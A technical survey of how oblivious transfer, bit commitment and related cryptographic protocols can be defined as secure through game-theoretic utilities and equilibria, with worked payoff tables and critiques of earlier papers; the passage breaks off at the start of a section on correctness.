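# Defining the security of oblivious transfer and bit commitment through utilities and equilibria

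## The protocols, their standard security, and the idea of a rational party

A two-party cryptographic protocol is a set of instructions that lets two people, or more often two computers, exchange messages and reach an agreed result although neither trusts the other. Cryptographers call such a protocol secure when a party who follows it comes to no harm, whatever the other party does. Researchers in rational cryptography, a younger field that borrows from game theory, instead assign both parties payoffs for outcomes such as keeping their own secret, learning the other's, getting the right result or being the only one to get it. They then ask whether each party does best by following the protocol. They have asked this about oblivious transfer and bit commitment in particular, two small protocols from which cryptographers build much larger ones.

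### Oblivious transfer, bit commitment and zero-knowledge proofs

In one-out-of-two oblivious transfer (OT), a sender has two messages, x₀ and x₁, and a receiver with a choice bit c gets the message with that number. The sender does not learn c, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. For example, a firm might sell reports on two companies. The buyer would rather not reveal which company interests her, and the firm does not want to hand over two reports for one fee. Michael Rabin introduced a first form of OT in 1981, and Shimon Even, Oded Goldreich and Abraham Lempel later developed the more useful one-out-of-two version.

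A simple construction uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The receiver prepares two public keys, numbered 0 and 1. She generates key c together with its private key, and picks the other at random in a way that leaves her without its private key. She sends both public keys to the sender, who locks x₀ with key 0 and x₁ with key 1 and returns both locked messages. The receiver can unlock only x_c, and the sender cannot tell which message that is because the two keys look alike.

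*A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Oblivious Transfer*, a 2012 paper by Haruna Higo, Keisuke Tanaka, Akihiro Yamada and Kenji Yasunaga, lists what an OT protocol of two messages must satisfy:

- Correctness: if both parties follow the protocol, the receiver outputs the message she chose, except with negligible probability.
- Privacy for the receiver: what the sender sees when c is 0 looks the same to him as what he sees when c is 1.
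- Privacy for the sender: for any program the receiver runs, there is one of the two messages that the sender could swap for another of equal length without her noticing.

The sender's privacy is defined in a roundabout way because a cheating receiver need not have a choice bit, so the definition has to assign her one based on her program.

Bit commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, and sealed-bid auctions are an obvious use: each bidder commits to a bid before the deadline and opens it afterwards. As Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, describe the usual form, the sender feeds the message x and a random number r into a public function and hands over the output, the commitment. To open it he reveals x and r, and the receiver recomputes the function to check. Higo, Tanaka and Yasunaga, in *Game-Theoretic Security for Bit Commitment* (2013),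 state the standard requirements for a single bit:

- Hiding: whatever program the receiver runs during the commit phase, she cannot guess the bit before the open phase with probability better than 1/2 plus a negligible amount.
- Binding: whatever program the sender runs, he has only a negligible chance of producing two openings, one for 0 and one for 1, that the receiver would both accept.
- Correctness: an honest receiver accepts an honest opening, except with negligible probability.

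No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If only one value of x fits a given commitment, a receiver with unlimited time can try every x and every r until she finds the match. *Lecture 19* of MIT's cryptography course, for example, requires binding to hold even against an all-powerful sender, so hiding can hold only against receivers with limited computing time.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. For example, a user can log in to a server by proving that she knows her account's secret key without sending it. The usual teaching example, which *lecture 18* of the same course presents with locked boxes, uses a graph, which is a set of dots with lines (edges) between some of them. The prover claims to know how to colour the dots with three colours so that no edge joins two dots of the same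 colour. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, locks each dot's colour in its own box and gives the boxes to the verifier. The verifier names one edge, the prover unlocks the boxes for the dots at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They then repeat the process with a fresh shuffle.

A prover with a valid colouring always passes, a property called completeness. Soundness is the protection against a bluffing prover. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one edge must be bad, so in a graph with ten edges the verifier catches the bluff with probability at least 1/10 in each round. The chance of surviving 200 rounds is at most 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion.

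The zero-knowledge property means that the verifier learns nothing. Cryptographers prove it with a simulator, a program that knows no colouring but still produces conversations just like the real ones. The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will name and puts two different random colours into the boxes at its ends. If the verifier names another edge, the simulator discards the attempt and tries again. The verifier could therefore have worked out alone anything it could work out from a real conversation. In a digital version, commitments replace the boxes. Hiding protects the colours that stay locked, and binding stops the prover from changing a colour after hearing the edge. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to invert, every statement with a short, quickly checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

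### What counts as an attack

Each security property above, except correctness and completeness, assumes one honest party, who runs the prescribed program, and one attacker, who may run any efficient program. The property must hold against every such program. Correctness and completeness assume that both parties are honest. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the security parameter n, which can be thought of as the length of the keys. Cryptographers test each property separately. When they examine hiding, they treat the receiver as the attacker and ignore her other goals. As Higo and colleagues point out, the definition cannot describe someone who wants to break one property and preserve another at the same time.

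"Negligible" also has an exact meaning. A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n. The definition is restricted to large n because small keys offer no protection. As Psomas and colleagues remark, a blind guess at a five-bit key succeeds with probability 1/32. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. By contrast, 1/n³ is not negligible. At n = 128 it is only about one in two million, but an attacker who can make n³ attempts expects one success.

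A party's view is everything it sees in a run of the protocol: its input, its random numbers and the messages it receives. Two kinds of view are indistinguishable if every efficient program outputs 1 with nearly the same probability on both, with at most a negligible difference.

How freely the attacker may act depends on the adversary model, and the OT construction with two keys shows the difference:

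- A semi-honest receiver makes her keys as instructed, keeps a record of everything and afterwards tries to compute more than she should. She gets nowhere, because she lacks the private key. Goto and Shikata (2015), in *A Compiler of Two-Party Protocols for Composable and Game-Theoretic Security*, use protocols with this modest kind of security as the input to a general transformation.
- A fail-stop receiver also runs the prescribed program but may quit before any message. Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, in *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation* (2011), work in this model and assume that the other party learns of the abort.
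- A malicious receiver does what she likes. She makes both keys together with their private keys, and she reads both messages.

The construction therefore protects the sender in the semi-honest and fail-stop models but not in the malicious model, where it would need an extra check on the keys.

### Games, private inputs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Katz's 2008 survey for cryptographers, *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, gives a small example with abstract actions, which can be read as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

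| | Second waits | Second drives |
|---|---|---|
| First waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First drives | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a′, b) ≤ u₁(a, b) for every alternative a′ of the first player, and the same holds for the second player with the roles exchanged. "First waits, second drives" is an equilibrium because the first driver would get 0 instead of 1 by driving, and the second would get 2 instead of 3 by waiting. The same pair with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, and so is the pair in which each driver tosses a fair coin, since either action then yields 1.5 on average. If both wait, each driver gets 2, but this is not an equilibrium because either could get 3 by driving. Similarly, a protocol can be good for both parties if both follow it and still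 be unstable.

Parties to a protocol also hold private inputs, which game theorists call types. In OT, the sender's type is his pair of messages and the receiver's type is her choice bit. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for each type a player might have, and a player compares strategies by their average payoff over the other player's possible types. Computing this average requires a probability distribution over the types. For example, if the receiver's bit is a fair coin toss, a sender who guesses blindly is right half the time, so cheating helps him learn the bit only if it raises his chance of being right above one half.

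A protocol can be treated as a game in which each player chooses an efficient program to run. The prescribed program is the honest strategy, and every other efficient program is a deviation. Katz defines a computational Nash equilibrium as a choice of programs, one for each player, from which no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient program.

A guessing game in Psomas and colleagues shows why the definition ignores negligible gains. Player 1 commits to a string of n random bits. Player 2 names a string and gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. With an ideal commitment, such as a physical box, player 2 can do no better than guess at random. With a real one, she can pick some values for the string and the random number r, recompute the commitment and see whether it matches. If both are 64 bits long, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, and running 2⁴⁰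 tests, about a trillion, raises her expected payoff by roughly 2 × 2⁴⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁷, or 6 × 10⁻²⁷. Nobody would bother for so small a gain, but it is enough to rule out the honest guess under the exact definition of Nash equilibrium. Player 2 also has no best response, because for every efficient program there is a slightly slower one that tests one more combination. Ignoring negligible gains removes both problems.

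Computational Nash equilibrium is good enough when payoffs are fixed or otherwise moderate, but not when they grow exponentially. Psomas and colleagues change the game so that player 2's payoff starts at 1 and doubles with every correct bit. A random guess then earns (3/2)ⁿ on average, and the full string earns 2ⁿ. Hiding guarantees that her chance of breaking the commitment is negligible, but a chance of 1/√(2ⁿ) counts as negligible. With a prize of 2ⁿ, that chance still gives her an enormous expected gain. Their remedy, the pseudo-Nash equilibrium, compares average payoffs over a polynomial number of sample plays, in which an event of negligible probability will almost certainly not occur.

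### The attacker and the rational party

The standard definition assumes an attacker who wants to do damage regardless of what he loses, including his own secrets, and an honest party who follows instructions even when she could profit from breaking them. Higo and colleagues find both assumptions unrealistic, since real attackers may be reluctant to expose their secrets and ordinary users may pry a little if they are sure it is safe. In a game, either party may deviate, and both weigh what they would gain against what they would lose.

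Neither cryptographic nor game-theoretic security obviously implies the other. Suppose a flaw in an OT protocol lets the sender learn the receiver's choice bit, but only through an attack that also gives the receiver both of the sender's messages. If the sender values learning the bit at 1 and keeping the second message secret at 3, the attack leaves him worse off by 2, so he doesn't attempt it. Following the protocol can then be an equilibrium even though the protocol is insecure by the cryptographic definition. If the two values were swapped, he would gain 2 by attacking. A claim of game-theoretic security therefore means little unless one knows which utilities it assumes.

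A standard security proof shows that a party who follows the protocol is protected, but not that following it is in her interest. Oblivious transfer (OT) is designed to give the receiver one of the sender's messages. A sender who would prefer that the receiver got nothing, and who gains nothing else from the result, does best to stay silent, however well the protocol protects the other message. The gap is wider when the security proof itself assumes that participants are honest. Psomas and colleagues discuss blockchains, shared ledgers whose security proofs assume that most participants (by number, computing power or stake) are honest. If a reward depends on the times recorded in the ledger, and miners can manipulate those times, as earlier work showed for certain blockchains, then a rational miner may do so.

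Higo and colleagues add that the game seems more demanding because every party may misbehave, whereas the standard definition always keeps one party honest. This difference seems to matter less than it first appears, because a Nash equilibrium, like the standard definition, considers one deviation at a time, against a partner who follows the protocol. The main differences are in the parties' preferences and how each party trades one preference against another.

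### Where the idea came from

The rational party entered cryptography mainly through secret sharing. In Adi Shamir's scheme, a dealer splits a secret into n shares so that any m of them suffice to recover it and fewer reveal nothing. For m = 2, the shares are points on a straight line, and the secret is the height of the line at zero. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem with heirs who each hold a share of the location of a hidden pot of gold. Traditional secret sharing assumes good participants, who pool their shares, and a limited number of bad ones. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) replaced them all with people who want first to learn the secret and second to have as few others as possible learn it. If everyone must announce their share at the same moment, an heir never loses by staying silent, because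 her own announcement does not affect what she hears. When exactly m − 1 others announce, silence makes her the only one of those m to learn the secret, so nobody announces. Everyone announcing can still be a Nash equilibrium when m is smaller than n, so Halpern and Teague required a stricter equilibrium that survives the repeated deletion of such inferior strategies.

Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known maximum length meets this requirement. Nobody has a reason to send anything in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. They avoid this by hiding which round is the last. In a simple version for three players who need all three shares, each player tosses a coin and sends a share only on heads, and then all reveal their coins. If someone cheated, the game ends for good. Otherwise they try again with new shares until the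 secret is revealed. A player with heads who withholds her share learns the secret alone only if both others also have heads, which has probability 1/4. If the secret is worth 1 to her when everyone learns it and 0 when nobody does, she gains by cheating only if learning it alone is worth more than 4. For players who value that more, heads can be made less likely. In this simple version, a player with tails still learns the secret alone when the other two have heads, which Halpern and Teague prevent with a more elaborate toss. For two players who each hold half of a secret, they proved that no protocol meets the requirement, even with unlimited rounds.

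By the time of Katz's survey, several groups had built on this, nearly all using Halpern and Teague's preferences. Katz called the cryptographic and rational viewpoints incomparable, noted that researchers had not settled on a definition of rational computation, and thought it best to keep questions of rationality apart from questions of security against malicious parties. Three years later, Asharov and colleagues instead asked whether security as cryptographers already defined it could be stated as an equilibrium. They also objected that work on rational secret sharing treated a secret as learned either whole or not at all, whereas the standard definitions also count partial leaks. Their answer covered parties whose only possible deviation is to quit. The 2012 paper on OT and the 2013 paper on bit commitment extended the question to malicious parties, and Higo, Tanaka and colleagues (2016),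 in *Game-Theoretic Security for Two-Party Protocols*, treated both protocols together, each as a game between a rational sender and a rational receiver.

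## Payoff tables written by hand for three protocols

A simple way to turn a protocol into a game is to list the possible outcomes for each party and assign a number to each. *A Rational Approach to Cryptographic Protocols* (Caballero-Gil, Hernández-Goya and Bruno-Castañeda, 2007) does this for oblivious transfer, bit commitment, zero-knowledge proofs and three protocols in which both parties want the same thing. A party's payoff is its income minus its expenses. For example, learning a secret adds to its income, and having its own secret revealed adds to its expenses. The paper concludes that honest strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every case, but its own payoffs for oblivious transfer and bit commitment contradict this.

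### Four wishes and their source

The model uses four wishes: correctness, privacy, exclusiveness and voyeurism. They come from work on non-cooperative computation, a setting that Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) introduced in *Non-cooperative computation*. Several people each hold one input to a function. They report their inputs, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre, which computes the function and announces the result to everyone. Each person wants first to know the correct result and second for the others not to know it. The paper's example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, and each would also like to be the sole author.

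Whether people tell the truth about their inputs depends on the function they are computing. Suppose each person holds a 0 or a 1 and they want to know whether the number of ones is even. Misreporting one bit always reverses the answer, so a person who lies can work out the correct answer while everyone else believes the wrong one. Truth-telling also fails if one person's input can settle the result. If the function is "did everyone vote yes?", a person whose vote is no already knows the answer, so he can report a yes and perhaps mislead the rest. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, for yes-or-no inputs and results, these are the only two obstacles in the basic setting.

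They also remarked that cryptographers leave the parties' utilities implicit. McGrew, Porter and Shoham took up that point in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, which appeared in 2003, before the journal version of the earlier paper. They asked of protocols for computing a function on secret inputs, "if these protocols are the answer, what exactly is the question?" They added privacy and voyeurism to the two original wishes and went through all 24 ways of ranking the four. The rankings are lexicographic, so no gain on a lower wish can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one.

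The 24 rankings fall into four groups, and a majority vote among three people shows the differences:

- If exclusiveness ranks above correctness, truth-telling is not an equilibrium for this function or any other.
- If correctness comes first, all three report their votes truthfully.
- If privacy ranks above correctness, and correctness above exclusiveness, truth-telling fails. A person who voted no and hears that the majority said yes knows that both others voted yes.
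- If voyeurism comes first and correctness second, truth-telling works again, provided each vote is as likely to be yes as no. A yes and a no then give the same chance, 1/4, of finding out how both others voted, so a snoop has no reason to misreport.

Caballero-Gil and colleagues use the same four wishes, though they do not cite McGrew's paper. They drop the trusted centre, so the two parties deal with each other directly. They also replace the strict lexicographic ranking with numbers that can be added and subtracted, so a large enough gain in voyeurism can outweigh a loss of privacy. *Data Curation from Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022), a later paper on computing with a mediator, also abandons the lexicographic ranking but keeps correctness and privacy as the main wishes.

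### Rational exchange

Caballero-Gil and colleagues do acknowledge drawing on Levente Buttyán's doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Secure Services* (2002), which studied how two parties who distrust each other can exchange digital goods, such as a payment for a music file. A fair exchange protocol guarantees that an honest party never ends up at a disadvantage, but the practical ones need a trusted third party to be available. Rational exchange, a term Buttyán credits to Paul Syverson, guarantees only that a party who misbehaves gains nothing by it, though the other party may still be harmed.

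Buttyán's payment protocol is a good example:

1. The user sends the vendor a signed payment order. It contains a scrambled version of a random number that only she knows.
2. The vendor delivers the service.
3. The user reveals the number.
4. The vendor takes the order and the number to the bank, which moves the money to his account.

If the vendor has the order but not the number, he can still send the order to the bank. The bank then charges the user but does not pay the vendor, and the money might go to charity.

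Suppose the service is worth 5 to the user, costs the vendor 1 to provide and has a price of 3. If both are honest, each gains 2. A user who withholds the number pays 3 anyway, so she still gains 2, while the vendor loses 1. A vendor who does not deliver never gets the number, so he forgoes his profit of 2. Either party can therefore harm the other, but neither gains by doing so. The user's incentive to be honest is weak, because she does equally well either way. If she withholds the number, she pays only because the vendor sends the bank an order that earns him nothing.

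Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun (2003) formally defined rational exchange in *A Formal Model of Rational Exchange and Its Application to the Analysis*. Each party values the other's item at u⁺ and its own at u⁻, with u⁺ > u⁻ > 0. Its payoff is u⁺ if it receives without giving, u⁺ − u⁻ if the two swap items, 0 if nothing is exchanged and −u⁻ if it gives without receiving. An exchange protocol is rational if it is a Nash equilibrium for both parties to follow it and neither would prefer the outcome of another Nash equilibrium.

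They proved that, under mild conditions, every fair exchange protocol is also rational. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a party can do better than a proper swap only by receiving without giving. A fair protocol prevents this, because a cheat who receives the honest party's item cannot stop the honest party from receiving the cheat's.

The converse is false, because Syverson's protocol is rational but not fair. The first party sends his item in encrypted form, with a commitment to the key that anyone can break after a long computation. The second party sends her item in return, and the first then sends the key. If he doesn't, she has given away her item and cannot yet open his, so the protocol is not fair. In *A Formal Analysis of Syverson’s Rational Exchange Protocol*, Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun (2002) proved that it is rational, but the proof relies on four assumptions about conditions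 outside the protocol. The first item must lose its value before anyone can break the commitment, as a short-term investment tip might. The first party must regard his item as lost once he has sent it, even though it is still encrypted. Someone, such as a court, must be able to fine him far more than the items are worth if he sends rubbish. The network must also deliver every message on time.

*Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols* criticises Buttyán and colleagues for considering only Nash equilibria that both parties like best, because it is unclear why the parties, each choosing alone, would arrive at one. In many protocols it is unclear why they would play a Nash equilibrium at all.

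Buttyán himself describes a limitation that matters more for the 2007 tables. His model cannot express that a party has limited computing power or is very unlikely to guess a secret number, so he removes by hand any move that forges a signature or guesses the user's random number. He admits that the resulting games are somewhat strange. The model also lets a party send any number of messages in a single round, more than it could in practice. This does not weaken a proof of rationality, because if a party with this extra freedom does best by being honest, so does a party without it.

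### How the 2007 model ranks the wishes

Caballero-Gil and colleagues still subtract losses from gains. They work in the malicious model and assume that whenever one party gains something, the other loses something. They think one should generally discard games whose payoffs can add up to more than zero, because the parties could agree to cheat together. In most of the protocols, a factor k, larger than 1, gives more weight to the more important concern. For example, a party that gains u from learning a secret and loses k·u from losing its own puts privacy above voyeurism. The results for the six protocols are as follows.

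| Protocol | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Fair exchange | Correctness over privacy | The same |
| Two-party computation | Privacy, then correctness, voyeurism, exclusiveness | The same |
| Coin tossing | Correctness and voyeurism over exclusiveness and privacy | The same |
| Oblivious transfer | Sender: voyeurism over exclusiveness | Receiver: privacy over correctness |
| Bit commitment | Sender: privacy over exclusiveness | Receiver: correctness over voyeurism |
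| Zero-knowledge proof | Prover: privacy over exclusiveness | Verifier: correctness over voyeurism |

These rankings are assumptions about what the parties might want, and some were chosen to make honesty look attractive. Caballero-Gil and colleagues concentrate on the case in which exactly one party is dishonest, and warn that otherwise some dishonest strategy may dominate the honest one, meaning that it does better whatever the other party does. For oblivious transfer, they note that a sender with no interest in a correct run would not send the secret.

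### Bit commitment as a prisoner's dilemma

In the bit commitment game, each party has one way to cheat. If the receiver learns the bit before the open phase, she gains u and the sender loses k·u. If the sender changes the bit after committing, he gains u and the receiver loses k·u. Otherwise both payoffs are zero. With k = 2 and u = 1 for both parties, the payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first.

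| | Receiver honest | Receiver looks early |
|---|---|---|
| Sender honest | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Sender changes the bit | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the receiver is honest, the sender gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. If she cheats by looking early, he gets −1 by cheating and −2 by being honest. He does better by cheating in both cases, and so does she, so the only equilibrium is for both to cheat and get −1 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would get 0 if both were honest.

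Caballero-Gil and colleagues say that if the sender is honest, the receiver will be too, because her other options bring no positive payoff. But a receiver who looks early at an honest sender's bit gets a payoff of 1. Their proviso about a single dishonest party does not help, because a single deviation is enough to earn that payoff and break the equilibrium.

Making k larger does not help either. A party's choice changes only the income part of its own payoff, while k multiplies the loss, which depends on the other party's choice. At k = 100, a party that is cheated would lose 100, but cheating would still add 1 to the cheater's payoff. Zero-knowledge proofs produce the same dilemma because their payoffs have the same form, with the prover cheating by bluffing and the verifier by extracting the secret.

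### Oblivious transfer when the secret arrives half the time

The 2007 paper uses the original form of oblivious transfer, from Rabin's *How to Exchange Secrets with Oblivious Transfer* (1981). The sender has one secret instead of two messages. The receiver gets the secret with probability 1/2 and knows whether she got it, but the sender doesn't know whether she did.

The sender publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and encrypts his secret so that anyone who can factor N can decrypt it. The receiver picks a random x and sends him the remainder when x² is divided by N. That remainder normally has four square roots. The sender can compute them because he knows the primes, but he can't tell which one she started from, so he returns one at random. Suppose N = 15 and x = 2. The receiver sends 4, whose roots are 2, 7, 8 and 13. If the sender returns 7, she subtracts 2 and gets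 5, a factor of 15. If he returns 8, she subtracts 2 and gets 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. If he returns 2 or 13 (which is 15 − 2), she learns nothing new. Real protocols use an N far too large to factor directly.

In the 2007 payoffs, the arrival of the secret costs the sender u and brings the receiver u. If the sender finds out whether it arrived, he gains k·u and she loses (k + 1)·u. With k = 2 and u = 1:

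| Outcome | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Secret arrives, sender doesn't know | −1 | 1 |
| Secret arrives, sender knows | 1 | −2 |
| Secret doesn't arrive, sender doesn't know | 0 | 0 |
| Secret doesn't arrive, sender knows | 2 | −3 |

An honest run ends in the first or the third outcome, each with probability 1/2, giving the receiver an expected payoff of 1/2 and the sender −1/2. A sender who sends nothing gets at least 0, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Read literally, the table gives him 2, his highest payoff, because he knows that nothing arrived, which puts him in the last row. Caballero-Gil and colleagues saw that the sender might prefer silence and tried to prevent it by having him value voyeurism above exclusiveness, but on this reading the added weight on voyeurism makes silence more attractive.

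The paper also seems to misorder the sender's payoffs. It lists them from worst to best as −u, (k − 1)·u, 0 and k·u, but k is larger than 1, so (k − 1)·u is positive and belongs above 0. The printed order would be right if k were between 0 and 1, but then the sender would value voyeurism less than exclusiveness, contrary to the stated ranking. The misplaced value is the sender's payoff when the secret arrives and he knows it. The paper's argument for equilibrium is that, against an honest receiver, the sender can profit from prying only if the receiver has received the secret, so prying is a bad strategy. This would make some sense if that outcome were worse than nothing for him, but with k = 2 it brings him 1, against −1/2 for honesty.

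### Putting the chance of success into the payoffs

The tables leave out how well the protocol works. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* separates the game, which models the interaction and assigns a utility to each outcome, from the protocol, which is a plan of action within the game and may or may not be in equilibrium. In the 2007 tables, a party that decides to cheat always succeeds, so a sound commitment scheme gets the same table as one in which the sender reveals the bit at the start. Buttyán goes to the other extreme and deletes moves such as forging a signature, which amounts to giving them a probability of exactly zero. Attacks on real schemes usually have some small chance of success.

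Suppose an attempt to cheat at bit commitment succeeds with probability p, and the payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the receiver, p has to measure how much the attempt improves on a blind guess. Against an honest partner, a cheating party expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while an honest party still gets 0. If p is 1/100, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.01, so the dilemma remains with smaller payoffs. If p is negligible, so is the gain, and honesty is a computational Nash equilibrium. Hiding requires p to be negligible for the receiver, and binding requires the same for the sender. With these payoffs, then, honesty is an equilibrium essentially only when the scheme is secure in the ordinary cryptographic sense.

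A penalty for failed attempts would loosen the condition. If the penalty is c, the expected payoff of an attempt is p − (1 − p)·c, which is at most zero when p ≤ c/(1 + c). With c = 1, an attack that works half the time is not worth trying. Such a penalty supports Syverson's protocol, and it could deter a sender from trying to open a commitment the wrong way, because the receiver sees the failed opening. It can't deter a receiver who studies the commitment on her own computer, because nobody else knows that she has tried, so the scheme itself has to make her chance of success negligible.

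For oblivious transfer, the same change only partly solves the problem. If prying works with probability p, a sender who runs the protocol and pries expects −1/2 + 2p, so a negligible p removes his reason to pry. He still prefers to send nothing, because an honest run gives him −1/2 on average. He needs some benefit from a correct run, such as a fee. A fee of 1/2 is enough if silence brings him 0, but it must be at least 5/2 if silence counts as knowing the outcome and brings him 2. A workable definition for OT therefore needs utilities that depend on the protocol's actual probabilities of success and reward the sender when the receiver gets what she was promised.

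## Computing any function when a party can only quit: privacy and correctness as separate games

In the 2007 payoff tables, cheating always works by assumption. A game can instead take the chance of success from the protocol itself, by letting one party run the protocol and then guess the other's secret from what it saw. In *Toward a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, the journal version of their 2011 paper, Asharov, Canetti and Hazay (2015) used this idea to argue that two standard security properties, privacy and correctness, each hold exactly when following the protocol is an equilibrium of a suitable game. The result covers protocols for any deterministic function of two inputs, but a party can deviate only by quitting.

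They describe it as the first time game theory captured a traditional cryptographic notion of secrecy. Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013) note in *Rational Protocol Design* that Halpern and Pass had also investigated how equilibria relate to standard security.

### The fail-stop game

Suppose two firms want to know whether both are willing to merge. Each answers yes or no in private, and the result is yes only if both say yes. A firm that says no should not learn whether the other was willing.

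Each firm has a program that carries out the protocol. Before each message, the program works out what to send, and the firm then chooses one of two actions:

- Continue: the message goes out and the protocol moves on.
- Abort: both firms receive notice that the run is over, both programs produce an output from what they have so far, and the game ends.

A firm cannot change its input, its random numbers or the wording of a message. Asharov and colleagues compare the firm to a person whose device runs the protocol and who can only decide in each round whether to switch it on. The decision may depend on everything the firm knows at that point, including its own input.

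The honest strategy is to continue every time, and a deviation is any other efficient rule for when to quit. The question is whether honest play by both parties is a computational Nash equilibrium. Each party averages its payoff over a stated distribution of inputs, so the same protocol defines a different game for each choice of utilities and distribution. All payoffs in the privacy and correctness games lie between −1 and 1, so the exponentially large payoffs that Psomas and colleagues use to undermine computational Nash equilibrium cannot occur.

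### Privacy: the owner of the secret pays for a leak

The standard definition of privacy compares two runs of the protocol. One party has input b in both runs. The other has input a₀ in the first run and a₁ in the second, where a₀ and a₁ have the same length and f(a₀, b) = f(a₁, b). The protocol is private if the views of the party with input b are indistinguishable between the two runs, and if the same holds with the roles exchanged.

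The two runs must have the same result because the result alone can reveal a secret. If the second firm says yes to the merger, it can work out the first firm's answer from the result, and no protocol can prevent that. For some functions, this condition leaves nothing to protect. If two parties want to know whether their bits differ, each can work out the other's bit from its own bit and the result. A protocol in which they send each other their bits therefore counts as private.

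The privacy game closely follows the definition. One party owns the secret, which a fair coin sets to a₀ or a₁, and the other has the fixed input b. After the run, the other party's guess algorithm receives everything that party saw, along with both candidates, and outputs one of them. The owner gets −1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Supplying both candidates makes the test strict, because even a party who has narrowed the secret down to two values must be unable to tell which is the true one. A protocol is game-theoretically private if always continuing is an equilibrium for every choice of a₀, a₁ and b, for every efficient guess algorithm, and with either party as the owner.

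In the merger example, let the second firm's answer be no, and let the first firm's answer be yes or no with probability 1/2 each. The result is no in either case. If the first firm never starts, the second can only guess blindly and is right half the time, so the first firm's expected payoff is −1/2. Now suppose that the protocol has a flaw that reveals the first firm's answer in half of all runs and nothing in the other half. The second firm then guesses right with probability

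1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

and the first firm's expected payoff from running the protocol is −3/4. It gains 1/4 by staying out, so continuing is not an equilibrium. If the protocol leaks nothing, the first firm gets −1/2 either way and has no reason to quit.

When quitting is the only possible deviation, a leak can upset the equilibrium only by giving the owner a reason to quit. The game therefore has to punish the owner, and rewarding only the guesser would miss the leak. Suppose the second firm got 1 for a right guess and the first firm got nothing either way. The second firm would expect 3/4 from the flawed protocol and 1/2 from staying out, so it would continue. The first firm would have no reason to quit, and the flawed protocol would pass. Rewarding the guesser as well as punishing the owner would not strengthen the owner's reason to quit, so Asharov and colleagues leave the guesser's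 gain out.

Oddly, with these payoffs the owner never finds out whether the guess was right, so it has to judge the protocol in advance by how often such guesses succeed on average.

### From a distinguisher to a guess and back

By the privacy theorem, a protocol that computes f correctly is game-theoretically private if and only if it is private in the standard sense against parties who may quit. The proof converts a program that distinguishes between views into a guess algorithm, and vice versa.

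Suppose first that the protocol is not private. Then some efficient program D outputs 1 with probability p₀ on views from runs with a₀ and with probability p₁ on views from runs with a₁, and p₀ − p₁ is at least some non-negligible ε. The guess algorithm runs D and names a₀ if D outputs 1, and a₁ otherwise. It is right with probability

½·p₀ + ½·(1 − p₁) = ½ + ½·(p₀ − p₁) ≥ ½ + ε/2.

For example, if p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.3, the guess is right with probability ¾. The owner expects exactly −½ from never starting and at most −½ − ε/2 from continuing, so never starting is better by at least ε/2. An attacker who quits halfway poses no extra danger in this argument, because a program that reads the full view can ignore the later messages.

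For the other direction, suppose that for some guess algorithm the owner gains a non-negligible ε by deviating. Asharov and colleagues assume that the owner deviates by never starting, reasoning that any participation may leak something and so lower the payoff. Never starting gives a payoff of −½, so the guess must be right with probability at least ½ + ε when both parties continue. A program that outputs 1 whenever the guess is a₀ then distinguishes the two kinds of view, because its probability of outputting 1 differs between them by at least 2·(½ + ε) − 1 = 2ε. The protocol is therefore not private.

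The assumption in this second direction doesn't cover an owner that uses its own secret to decide whether to quit. Suppose the second firm's guess algorithm outputs "no" if the first firm quits at the start, and "yes" otherwise. If the first firm always continues, the guess is always "yes" and is right half the time. But if the first firm quits exactly when its answer is yes, the guess is always wrong. The first firm's payoff then rises from −1/2 to 0, even if the protocol leaks nothing. So if the definition covers every efficient guess algorithm, it excludes some perfectly private protocols.

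This guess algorithm is a poor one, because the opposite rule would always be right. But the game fixes the algorithm in advance, and the second firm has no payoff that would give it a reason to switch. At least two changes would repair the theorem. One is to require the owner to base its decision to quit only on the exchanged messages, not on its secret. The other is to let the guesser adapt its algorithm to the owner's strategy. The guesser can then always achieve a success rate of one half by tossing a coin, so no quitting strategy gives the owner a payoff above −1/2.

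### Correctness: a wrong result is worse than none

The standard definition of correctness applies only to runs that both parties complete. If a run stops early, a party may still output a guess, but it marks the output as a guess, and the definition does not count the guess as an error.

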